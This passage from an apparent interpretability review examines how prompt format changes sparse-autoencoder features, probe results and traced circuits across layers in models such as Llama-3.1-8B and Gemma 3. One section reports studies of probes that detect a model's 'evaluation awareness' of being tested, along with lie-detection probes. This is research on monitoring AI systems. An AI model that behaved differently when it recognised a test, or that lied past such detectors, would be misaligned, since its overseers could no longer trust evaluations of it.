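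Their second experiment tested whether these changes matter to something that reads the features. They trained linear classifiers on SAE features to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, then applied them unchanged to the altered prompts. For such a classifier, the effect of a format change on the score is exact:

change in score = Σ w_f δ_f

Here δ_f is the change in feature f, and w_f is the classifier's weight on that feature. A large change in a feature with zero weight has no effect on the score, and changes that push it in opposite directions cancel.

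The number of changed features poorly predicted the effect on the classifier. In Llama-3.1-8B, format wrappers reversed 6.9% of the classifier's decisions and punctuation edits reversed 7.1%, although punctuation edits disturb far fewer features on average. In Gemma 3 4B, wrappers reversed 8.0% and punctuation edits 4.2%. Across all the alterations, the size of the main recurring feature changes had a rank correlation of 0.12 with the loss of the classifier's margin in Gemma and −0.03 in Llama. These classifiers aren't part of the language models, so the results don't measure how the models' own answers changed. But later layers also give some features more weight than others, so there is no reason to expect a raw count to predict changes in those answers any better.

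### Medical features and multiple-choice answers

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), the choice of token almost completely determines the result. The study tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B on how soon the patients in 60 messages should seek care. The models answered in free text in one format, while in the other an instruction and four lettered options followed the same message. Free text raised the 4B model's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered the 12B model's from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen's fell from 75.0% to 68.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

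Three features that respond to medical text were selected in each model. In at least 98% of cases, these features were most active somewhere in the patient's message, and their peak strengths were nearly the same in both formats. Randomly chosen features of similar strength varied much more between formats.

The patient's message comes before the multiple-choice instruction, so its vectors had to be the same in both formats. The stability of the medical features is therefore not evidence that the models understand the case equally well in both. When the researchers counted only tokens in the message, the random features were just as stable as the medical ones. Their result shows that the medical features respond to the patient's story and that the random ones often respond to the answer options. It can't show whether the options change how a model uses the story. Fraile Navarro and colleagues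 also caution that stable medical features don't establish that the model has the right triage decision.

The three medical features were inactive at the last token of the multiple-choice prompt in all 60 cases, in all three models. The Jaccard index between the top 20 features in the two formats was 0.000 for Gemma 4B, 0.001 for Gemma 12B and 0.324 for Qwen. Of the features found only in the multiple-choice list, 87–95% were most active on the instruction or the answer options.

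For the same prompts in the same Gemma layer, feature overlap is complete when measured in the patient's message and practically zero when measured at the end of the prompt. The near-zero overlap is less surprising given how the prompts end. The free-text prompt ends with the patient's own punctuation, and the model is about to write prose, whereas the other ends after an answer key, and the model is about to write a single letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that comparing the last content token in each format would be better.

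Information can be present in both formats even when their top features don't overlap. The researchers trained probes to detect whether a case might need emergency care and scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency. At the last token in Gemma 4B, where the two formats' top-20 feature lists had nothing in common, the AUC was 0.87 for multiple choice and 0.88 for free text. A probe can use weaker features that a top-20 list leaves out. In Qwen, which had the highest overlap, the probes did no better than guessing.

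The researchers matched their random comparison features to the medical ones by strength, because most features in a large dictionary don't fire on any given set of prompts. A feature that never fires has a strength of zero in both formats, so it looks perfectly stable. A comparison group drawn at random would consist mostly of such features and would make almost anything else look sensitive to format.

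They also tried to change the 4B model's answers through the features most closely aligned with the difference between formats. Removing three of these features, or pushing the activations towards the free-text average, changed at most 2 of the 60 multiple-choice answers. The removal took away only about 0.4% of the vector's length on an average token, so this is weak evidence that the features don't matter. Even so, the researchers could not use the clear difference in features to control the answer.

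### What a shared feature responds to

Even a reliable count of shared features does not show what they respond to. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), gives reason to distrust feature labels. The study began with features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, and took the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. Other researchers have treated features selected this way as representing reasoning.

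Ma and colleagues took text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination, but this includes small effects. In the main experiments, 23–66% of features showed a large effect.

A language model then searched for counterexamples for 248 of the features that passed this test. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning so that the feature barely activated. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and many features with good labels might also fail it. The study also leaves open whether groups of features represent reasoning together.

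The finding matters here because formats differ in the kind of detail that these features picked up. If both prompts activate a feature labelled "comparison", the feature may be responding to the word "bigger", which appears in both, rather than to anything the model does with the two numbers. A feature can also be missing from one format's list because the wording around the question changed, even though the model processes the question the same way.

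### The same activations through a different SAE

A second SAE trained on the same layer might also give a different count. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They called a feature shared if it had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The shared fraction was 42% in Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features per SAE, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. It was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for an older type of SAE trained with a different sparsity penalty.

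Training the SAE with a different seed could change the overlap between two formats, though not necessarily, because both formats go through the same SAE. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for questions, while another has one for questions after "Q:" and one for all other questions. The simple and Q&A prompts would share a question feature only in the first SAE, even though the model's activations are identical whichever SAE is used. The percentages above don't measure how often this happens, because Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries, not prompts. Their main results also concern SAEs trained on MLP outputs, whereas Sandoval's SAEs take the residual stream as input.

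Sandoval's SAEs also came from the base model, not the instruction-tuned one. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in six pairs of models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs on base models and measured the variance in the activations that the SAEs failed to explain. This unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary training data to chat conversations, and by another 2–3% when the model changed from base to chat. The transferred SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, although the transfer made very little difference for the Qwen2.5 models.

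These losses are small enough that using base-model SAEs was reasonable, but they may not be equal across formats. Most of the loss came from the type of text, so a base-model SAE probably describes a chat prompt less accurately than a plain one. Some of the apparent difference between the two prompts could therefore come from the SAE.

Galichin and colleagues also passed identical text through each base model and its chat version. On the 13–17% of tokens where the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors was below 0.9, they found Jaccard indices between 0.1 and 0.5 for the active features. Fine-tuning can therefore change the active features as much as a format wrapper does. Galichin and colleagues interpret this as the two models using the same set of features differently.

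### Why overlap can rise and fall between layers

Sandoval's account depends on the change from one layer to the next, but each layer has its own SAE, so the dip and the peak could come from differences between the SAEs.

Suppose that 12 of the top 20 features are shared at layer 6, and that the model's activations hardly change at layer 7. If layer 7's SAE happens to have separate Q&A and plain-text versions of ten of those features, the overlap falls from 12 features (60%) to 2 (10%), the same drop that Sandoval reports. If the SAE at layer 10 has general features instead, the overlap rises again. The formats would then appear to separate and re-entangle without any such change in the model.

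I don't know that this happened in Llama Scope, but there is good evidence that SAEs differ with depth in ways that would affect a count:

- Some published collections have more active features at some layers than at others. Mei and Ma list averages of 92, 74 and 75 for three layers of Mistral 7B. For Llama Scope they list about 50 at all three layers they used, so this is unlikely to explain Sandoval's curve.
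- Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different seeds agreed less in early layers and in the last layer than in the middle.
- In Gemma 3 4B, Ma and colleagues found that features were more closely tied to particular tokens in early and late layers. This would raise the overlap at a word that both prompts contain and lower it at the end, where one prompt has "Answer:" and the other has "A:".
- In Gemma 3 12B, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that medical features were less stable across formats than random ones at layer 24 but more stable at layer 31. They think that their selection method picked features for medical words at the earlier layer, and that the answer options activated those features too.

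A jump from 2 shared features to 16 within three layers could come from differences between individually trained SAEs or from a real change in the model. Gradual trends with depth can't easily explain it.

A more convincing curve would use many questions, several values of k, and a token that means the same thing in both formats. It would also show the overlap for unrelated prompts and for paraphrases at each layer. If the gap between the overlap across formats and the overlap for unrelated prompts still narrowed and widened at the same layers, and did so with SAEs from several seeds, that would be good evidence that the model represents the two formats more similarly at some depths than at others. It would still not identify which shared features affect the answer.

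Another check, which takes less compute and needs no SAE, is to calculate the cosine between the two formats' activations at each layer from 7 to 10, after subtracting that layer's average activation. If the cosine hardly changes across these layers while the number of shared features jumps from 2 to 16, the jump probably comes from the SAEs.

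## Where in the layers formats can be told apart

Sandoval claims that the two formats are alike up to layer 6, apart at layer 7 and alike again at layer 10. Researchers can test such a claim on the model's activations with probes and simple geometry, without an SAE. They have plotted separation by layer for prompt styles, tasks, languages, and true and false statements, and the curves have different shapes. None shows the quick separation and return that Sandoval describes.

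### How to draw a separability curve

To plot how well two prompt formats separate at each layer, a researcher collects that layer's activations for many prompts in each format and calculates the separation between the two groups. The result depends on which measure of separation the researcher uses.

Probe accuracy is the share of prompts whose format a linear classifier identifies correctly. It must be measured on prompts the classifier wasn't trained on, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions the classifier can perfectly fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 training prompts, even a random one.

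Another measure divides the distance between the formats' average activations by the spread within each format:

D = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / σ

Here μ_A and μ_B are the averages, and σ is the standard deviation along the line that joins them. If both groups are normally distributed along that line with the same standard deviation, the best cut-off classifies a fraction Φ(D/2) of prompts correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This accuracy is 99.997% for D = 8 and 99.4% for D = 5. Two formats can therefore move much closer together with little change in a probe's accuracy, so a flat accuracy curve near 100% is not evidence against "re-entangling".

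Principal angles compare the directions along which two groups of activations vary. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each group. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The average squared cosine of these angles runs from 0, when all the directions are at right angles, to 1, when one group's directions lie inside the other's. Two random planes score about 0.016 in 128 dimensions and 0.0005 in 4,096, so a score near zero may be due to chance. The score also doesn't depend on each group's average activation. If changing the format adds the same vector to every activation, a probe can identify the format perfectly even though the principal angles are all zero.

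A two-dimensional plot can show two formats completely mixed at a layer where a probe tells them apart with almost no errors. Most such plots use principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the two directions with the most variation. Suppose activations vary by question topic with a standard deviation of 10 along each of two directions. The format shifts them by 4 along a third direction, where the standard deviation within each format is 0.5. The variance is about 4 along the third direction and 100 along each of the other two, so PCA leaves out the third and the plot shows a single cloud. But D is 4/0.5 = 8, and a probe would be right 99.997% of the time. If variation between topics grows with depth while the format's shift stays the same, the formats will seem to merge over a series of plots.

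### Probes that detect the format

Some researchers use probes to look for "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. They usually train the probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in both format and purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from purpose by crossing format (benchmark or casual) with context (evaluation or deployment). Its probes used the activation at the prompt's last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Sandoval studied.

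The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and casual user messages, matched for length. The paired probe learned from all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
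| Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue test | Casual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages from ShareGPT | Casual | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as test items | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. When user messages were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. The ending of the prompt also seems to affect the result. The probe flagged only 55–70% of some multiple-choice rewrites when they contained a filled-in answer field, but 94–95% after Devbunova removed the field.

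The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts. All the casual evaluation prompts are MuTual dialogues, and another language model wrote all the benchmark-style deployment prompts from ShareGPT messages. A probe that had only learned to recognise MuTual's dialogues and the rewritten messages would score just as well. The paired probe also classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although both are collections of harmful requests for testing models. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. The result also suggests that the probe may not have learned a general concept of evaluation. A fairer test would leave all prompts from one source out of training and test the probe on them.

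Devbunova's results barely change with depth. At the five reported layers, from layer 8 to the last, the standard probe misclassified 94.3–94.6% of the rewritten messages and the paired probe 4.8–7.2%. Probes can therefore still detect the benchmark format throughout the range where Sandoval reports re-entangling. The two findings are compatible, because a probe needs only a few distinguishing features, and two top-20 lists with 80% overlap still leave four features unique to each format. Devbunova tested no layer before 8, so the results can't confirm or rule out a separation at layer 7.

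A model's answers can differ considerably from what a probe finds in its activations. In a June 2026 follow-up, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues gave Devbunova's prompts to open models and scored the models' own judgements about whether each prompt was a test. The best model had an AUC of 0.622, where 0.5 is guessing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed prompts, because it too relied on format.

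Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on another dataset, which asks models whether a situation is a test or real use. When the questions were reworded, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probes kept an AUC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the models have a "format-invariant" representation of evaluation. This goes further than their evidence, because they report no probe results on the crossed prompts. If the reworded questions kept some surface difference between tests and real use, the probes could have relied on that difference.

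Some causal evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where adding the direction that separates the two contexts at layers 4, 9 and 15 changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, while adding random vectors did not. Across 35 models, the layer where a simpler probe worked best was typically 46% of the way through the network. On the same dataset, the simpler probe's highest AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the more complex probe, so the height of a separability curve depends heavily on the kind of probe.

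### Truth directions in different conversations

Format can also affect how well a probe for something other than format works. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in three formats, each ending with the assistant's true or false claim. They trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, again at the last token. Probes trained on plain statements worked well on all three formats, as did probes trained on one conversation format when tested on the others.

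The probe transferred poorly when small talk followed the claim, at every layer tested. The model may represent truth differently in longer conversations, or the last token of the small talk may carry little information about a claim made earlier. To test this, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every conversation with the same request to check it for lies, and transfer to longer conversations improved greatly. A closing request to count letters helped less but was still better than none. Much of the failure therefore came from where the probe read the activations, though the representation may also differ in longer conversations.

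They also subtracted each format's average activation on each topic before training the probe. This removes any constant shift between formats, so the experiment tests only whether truth varies along the same direction in each. A truth probe could therefore transfer well between formats even if another probe could tell them apart perfectly.

*Did you lie?* (2026) extends the idea of a fixed ending with a lie detector that asks the model whether it lied and probes the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The median accuracy across models, averaged over lies and truths, was 0.82 with "Did you lie?" and 0.79 with questions about honesty or truthfulness. Each wording had its own probe, so the similar scores don't show that one probe would work for all three.

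Two conditions can share a direction even when a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe for one kind of lying in Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of about 0.28 on other kinds of falsehood, so it usually ranked true and false examples in the wrong order. But a single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

A probe trained on one format can fail on another even when both formats share a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Suppose true statements are 1 unit higher than false ones along direction g in both format A and format B, but along direction s they are 3 units higher in A and 3 units lower in B. A probe that takes the difference between the averages in A has weights (1, 3). In B, it scores true statements 8 units below false ones (1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8), so it ranks them in the wrong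 order. Pooling the two formats cancels s and leaves weights of (1, 0), which work in both. A probe trained on one format tends to mix shared and format-specific directions, so its failure on another format can't show how much of each the model has.

### Shared, separate and mixed again in small models

The closest match to "separate, then recombine" comes from small transformers trained on artificial data. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, generated each training sequence from a hidden task, such as rolling a die with a particular bias. Three common tasks supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rare tasks supplied the rest. With enough rare tasks, the models learned to recognise the common tasks and to estimate any other task from the sequence so far.

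The average activations for the three common tasks define a plane. At each layer, Yan and colleagues searched outside this plane for the directions that mattered most to rare tasks. They then suppressed those directions and measured the damage as a percentage of the improvement the model normally gets from context, so 100% means the whole improvement is lost.

They describe three phases, which are clearest in a 16-layer model trained on linear regression:

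- In layers 0–4, suppressing the directions also damaged the common tasks, by 95–253%.
- In layers 9–12, it damaged the common tasks by at most 15%, while new tasks lost most or all of the benefit of context. The main results put that loss at 85% and an appendix at 130–175%.
- In the last two layers, it damaged both again.

The early phase doesn't appear in every model. In the dice model, suppression in layers 0–4 damaged the common tasks by only 1–21%. The late phase is more consistent, with damage to common tasks at the last layer rising to about 80% in the dice model and 113% in a model trained on Markov chains (sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one).

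Interventions show that the two kinds of task become causally entangled again at the last layer, but the angles don't reveal this. Suppressing directions at that layer damaged the common tasks even though every direction was chosen to be perpendicular to the plane of common tasks. In the Markov model, a search without that restriction found directions whose overlap with the plane was 0.145 at layer 0 and 0.079 at layer 1, well above the 0.016 expected by chance. At layers 2 to 5, the overlap was no higher than chance. A principal-angle curve would therefore show the two kinds of task separating and staying separate.

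A probe gives another curve for the same model. At layer 2, the directions from which a probe could decode information about new tasks had an overlap of 0.995 with the common-task plane, compared with 0.004 for the directions that mattered to the model's predictions.

Yan and colleagues looked for similar geometry in 12 pretrained models, using prompts with examples of tasks such as translation. The common-task directions explained the activations best between 41% and 71% of the way through the network, and less well towards the end. Gemma-3-4B didn't separate familiar tasks from unusual ones. Yan and colleagues did not intervene on these models, and they compared tasks rather than formats, so it is unclear whether the three phases apply to the same question written in two formats.

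### From reading the prompt to forming the answer

In larger models, whether a direction affects the answer also depends on the layer. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions such as which month comes four months after January. One intervention shifted the activation of a word in the question towards another value, such as from January to February. The other shifted the last token's activation towards those that normally precede a different answer.

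Changing the question's words worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the last token worked in the last third. The same pattern appeared with days of the week and hours on a clock. This is probably because attention has already copied the needed information to the last token by the later layers. The word "January" can still be easy to decode at its own position, but changing it there has little effect. Similarly, two formats could be clearly separated at the question's words in a late layer without that separation having much effect.

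Haim and McNamee also compared activations on ordinary text. In later layers, two vectors tended to point in more similar directions when the model's next-token predictions were more similar. They found no such relationship between different words in early layers. Two formats may therefore become more similar in late layers because the model is about to output the same thing. If both of Sandoval's runs were about to output "9", the first token of either number, high overlap at layer 31 would be unsurprising even if the model had compared the numbers in different ways. A multiple-choice prompt that calls for a letter and an open question that calls for a sentence should stay further apart.

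Yan and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they used yes/no questions to give the model a persona. At layer 12, the activations for different questions converged on the persona. At the last layer, they split according to whether the persona would answer "Yes" or "No".

### The opposite profile in multilingual models

Translations of a sentence resemble two formats in that the content stays the same, but the layers behave almost the opposite way from Sandoval's account. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They extracted features with a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of several layers' MLPs at once, and measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across languages:

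H = −Σ p_l log p_l

Here p_l is language l's share of the text samples that activate the feature, after adjusting for the number of samples in each language. The score is scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0 for a feature active in one language, 0.43 for one split evenly between two, and 1 for one used equally in all five.

The average was low in early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. Harrasse and colleagues found the same curve in Llama-3.2-1B and in a model trained without English, where it peaked at layers 5 and 6. The curve was flat in a four-layer model.

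This pattern makes sense for languages because a translation changes nearly every input and output token, so the first and last layers have to handle different material. Two formats of one question share most of their input words and may share the answer too, which removes the main reason for those layers to differ. When the formats require different kinds of answer, the late layers should differ more, as they do between languages. This fits Feldhus and colleagues' account of judging models, in which the format-specific parts are at the end.

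The early part of the multilingual curve is uncertain. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also examined Llama 3.2 1B, but found language-specific features mostly in the middle and late layers, and features shared by 9 to 15 languages mostly in the early and middle layers. The two studies agree that late layers are more language-specific but disagree about the early layers. Their methods could explain the disagreement. One averaged over features, weighted by how often they were active, while the other counted only the features that passed a strict test, 540 out of two million.

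Text length also affects measured feature overlap. In *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee revisited Anthropic's earlier comparison of translated texts and found that the Jaccard index of active features rose as the samples got longer. They suspect that weak, spurious activations or features unrelated to meaning may be responsible. Layer curves made from texts of different lengths may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to how the model handles meaning.

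### Whether "separate, then recombine" is general

| Conditions compared | Models | Measure | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formats of one question | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Shared SAE features | Alike to layer 6, apart at 7, alike at 10, then falling and rising again |
| Benchmark and casual prompts | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probe | Separable throughout layers 8–31 |
| Common and new tasks | Three small models | Suppressing directions | Separate in the middle, mixed at the end, mixed early in some models |
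| Common and new tasks | One small model | Principal angles | Some overlap at first, then separate to the end |
| Five languages | 12-layer models, Llama-3.2-1B | Feature activity across languages | Apart, shared in the middle, apart |
| Many languages | Llama 3.2 1B | Counts of selected features | Shared early, language-specific later |

"Separate, then recombine" is one of several observed profiles, and there is no good evidence that it is general. The small models come closest to it, but their recombination happens in the last layers and appears in interventions, not in the angles. Sandoval's recombination happens a third of the way through the layers and appears in a count of features for one question. The multilingual curves suggest that the profile depends on whether the two conditions differ in their input, their output or both, which would make a single profile for all formats unlikely.

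The depth at which two formats look alike is also a poor guide to where an intervention will work. Haim and McNamee's results suggest that changes to the question's words should affect Llama 3.1 8B's answer up to about layer 21, whether or not the formats overlap there. Sandoval's layer-10 repair falls within that range, so re-entangling isn't needed to explain its success. But the results don't explain why the repair fails at layers 9 and 11.

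## Circuits traced in two formats

Feature counts and probes detect anything two formats have in common, whether or not it affects the answer. A circuit includes only the attention heads, MLPs and connections that account for a particular behaviour, so comparing circuits should better show where the model produces its answers in each format. Researchers have traced circuits for ratings and yes/no questions, for instructions and examples, and for sums in symbols and in words. They usually find a moderate overlap, but its size poorly predicts whether one format's circuit works for the other.

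### Edge attribution patching

Because the residual stream carries the output of every earlier head and MLP, researchers can draw a transformer as a graph, with an edge from each part to every later part that reads its output. For one task on Gemma-3-12B, Feldhus and colleagues had about 1.46 million edges to consider. Patching each one separately would take 1.46 million runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once:

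1. Take two prompts with the same template and number of tokens but opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. Call one "clean" and the other "corrupted".
2. Choose a number that summarises the output. For ratings from 1 to 5, Feldhus and colleagues use the expected rating, EV = Σ r · P(r).
3. Run the model on both prompts and record what each part writes.
4. Run a backward pass on the corrupted prompt to get the gradient of EV with respect to each part's input.
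5. Score the edge from each sender S to each receiver R:

score(S → R) = m (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

6. Combine the scores over many pairs, rank the edges by absolute score, and keep the top k. The heads and MLPs that these edges connect are the circuit's nodes.

Here m is 1 if the clean prompt has the higher expected rating and −1 if it has the lower, so that pairs in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose m is 1, the sender's output differs by (2, −1) between the two runs, and the gradient at the receiver is (0.3, 0.1). The score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so giving this receiver the sender's clean output should raise the expected rating by about half a point. For an edge between two tokens, the score is also multiplied by the attention weight between them.

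Both prompts in a pair use the same template, so a part that only detects the template produces the same output in both runs, and its edges score zero. EAP therefore leaves out parts that detect the format, even if the answer depends on them. A rating circuit contains the parts that carry the difference between a good and a bad sentence when the model has to give a rating.

The score is only an estimate, because it assumes that the output changes in proportion to the sender's. To check a circuit, researchers measure its faithfulness, or how much of the behaviour it reproduces when everything else runs on corrupted activations:

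faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Each term is the value of the chosen output measure. The result is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model, and can be above 1 or below 0. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, kept the top 5% of edges and found that plain EAP had a faithfulness below 0.3 in 17 of 59 tests, even on the kind of data used to find the circuit. EAP-IG, a refinement that uses gradients from several points between the two prompts, scored above 0.3 in all 69 tests.

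### How much overlap to expect

Researchers compare two circuits with the Jaccard index of their nodes or their edges. Node overlap is more lenient than edge overlap. If one circuit has the edges A → B and B → D, and another has A → D and B → D, they share all three nodes but only one of the three distinct edges across both circuits.

Feldhus and colleagues retraced their circuits after smaller changes, which helps in interpreting the overlap between formats. The table gives edge overlaps at k = 200. Every row except the fourth is for Qwen2.5-7B on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

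| What differs between the two traces | Edge overlap |
|---|---|
| Which half of the sentence pairs the researchers used | 65–70% |
| The wording of the instruction | 74.9% |
| The wording and the field labels | 52.4% |
| The judging task (several tasks, two models) | 24–49% |
| The rules for the backward pass | 37% |
| Nothing in common except by chance | Below 5% |

Rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than using different sentences did. Replacing labels such as "Premise:" with "Statement A:" changed it more, even though the model still had to give a rating from 1 to 5. On a sentence-similarity task with only 50 edges kept, the overlap was 62.1% after rewording alone and 17.7% after both rewording and relabeling. Part of any difference between two formats' circuits may therefore come from the words used as labels rather than the kind of answer requested.

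The tracing method can matter more than any of these changes. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found by ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges by running the model instead of using gradients, shared only about 3% of its edges with the EAP circuit, in a comparison limited to 10 pairs of prompts. That is about 11 times the overlap expected by chance, but if the two circuits came from different formats, it would look as if the model used unrelated mechanisms for them. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that models have several routes to the same judgement and that each method picks out different ones. If so, low overlap is weak evidence that a model processes two formats differently.

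### Rating circuits and yes/no circuits

For their main comparison, Feldhus and colleagues traced two circuits on the same items, one for a rating from 1 to 5 and one for a label such as yes or no. They did this for five models and five tasks, from judging grammar to judging restaurant reviews. They call the part the two circuits share the "Latent Evaluator" because they think it forms the judgement. They call the remaining parts "Task Formatters" and attribute the inconsistent answers to them.

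Most of the rating circuits pass the faithfulness test. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the rating difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, while restoring random edges recovered almost none. The main exception is Gemma-3-12B, where recovery was near zero on reviews and on chatbot response quality.

For grammar judgements on Gemma-3-12B, the paper reports 3 heads shared by both circuits, 9 only in the rating circuit and 5 only in the classification circuit. An appendix lists 7 classification-only heads, which would bring the total to 19 instead of 17.

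The three shared heads are in layers 45, 46 and 47, the last three in the model. All nine rating-only heads come earlier, in layers 6 to 44, as do six of the seven classification-only heads in the appendix. This order doesn't fit the idea that the model forms a judgement in shared heads and then formats it in separate ones. Feldhus and colleagues describe the shared heads as passing information from the end of the question to the position where the model writes its answer, which sounds more like delivering a judgement than forming one.

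Their case for a shared judging stage therefore depends mainly on middle-layer MLPs, which appear in the circuit diagrams at the words being judged. In three of the five models, the combined Latent Evaluator used for the ablation tests contains no attention heads.

The set of format-specific heads is also uncertain. Four of the ten heads that the two formats share on the sentence-similarity task are rating-only on the grammar task. When Feldhus and colleagues changed the rules for the backward pass, the Latent Evaluator for grammar contained 31 heads instead of 3. Some of this instability comes from the method's cutoff. A head that ranks just inside the top 200 edges for ratings and just outside for yes/no answers counts as rating-only, even if it influences both almost equally. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 1,000 edges increased the number of shared parts on the grammar task from 28 to 177.

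The account does get some support from the final layers, where the rating circuit for sentence similarity overlapped less with the yes/no circuit for the same task than with the rating circuits for other tasks. Near the output, the requested answer format seems to matter more than what the model is judging.

We could test whether one format can be changed alone by removing the rating-only parts and checking whether the yes/no answers stay the same. Feldhus and colleagues don't report this experiment, although they conclude that repairs can target the formatter without changing the judgement.

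### What removing the shared parts damages

In the test of factual knowledge mentioned earlier, they removed the shared parts from each model, which were the combined Latent Evaluators from three tasks. As a control, they made three random removals of the same size. Each table entry gives accuracy before and after removal, with the average for random removals in brackets.

| Model | Parts removed | Clinical questions | Abstract algebra | True/false claims | Completing a fact |
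|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 → 48 (20.3) | 56 → 25 (20.7) | 81.5 → 84.0 (48.0) | 44.7 → 4.7 (3.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 76 → 47 (22.3) | 35 → 29 (21.7) | 78.5 → 47.5 (48.7) | 62.7 → 5.7 (11.5) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 → 18 (55.7) | 47 → 22 (27.7) | 80.5 → 79.5 (76.8) | 60.3 → 49.7 (62.9) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88 → 85 (63.0) | 59 → 57 (49.3) | 87.0 → 81.0 (74.8) | 62.3 → 54.0 (53.9) |
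| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79 → 82 (80.0) | 47 → 47 (44.7) | 82.5 → 82.5 (81.0) | 59.3 → 46.3 (62.3) |

Feldhus and colleagues call every model except Gemma-3-12B "modular" because removing the judging parts usually did less damage than removing random ones. Removing the judging parts could still do a lot of damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the algebra score to 25%, which is chance level with four options, and almost eliminated the model's ability to complete facts.

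Random removals also left Qwen2.5-7B almost unable to complete facts. Because both kinds of removal brought the score close to zero, comparing them can't show whether fact recall depends on the judging parts in particular. Feldhus and colleagues nonetheless conclude that recall doesn't pass through those parts in the Qwen and Llama models.

The random control may also be too destructive. A transformer has one MLP per layer, so removing nine from Qwen2.5-7B disables about a third of them. The random draws can include the first few MLPs, which every later layer depends on, while the Latent Evaluator is mostly in the middle and late layers. A control matched for depth would be fairer, but it would be hard to build with so few MLPs to choose from.

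The true/false result for Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence of separation. The model scored 84.0% without its judging parts (the Latent Evaluator) and 48.0% after random removals, so it can check claims without those parts.

On Gemma-3-12B, removing only the three shared heads reduced clinical accuracy from 79% to 63%, while removing three random heads had no such effect. Removing the shared heads barely harmed performance on true/false claims or fact completion. Feldhus and colleagues think the clinical questions suffer because the model has to decide which option is more correct. But judging whether a claim is true also involves a decision, and the model could still do that. If the clinical questions had the usual lettered options, the three heads might instead help the model choose a letter. The drop in accuracy would then reflect the test's format and would be weak evidence about whether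 judging is entangled with knowledge.

### Moving a judgement between formats

If both formats share a judgement, moving it from one to the other should change the answer. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the Latent Evaluator's activations when a model gave a high rating, then inserted them as the model processed a yes/no prompt about an item it would normally reject. They counted how often the answer changed to "Yes", or to "Entailment" on MNLI.

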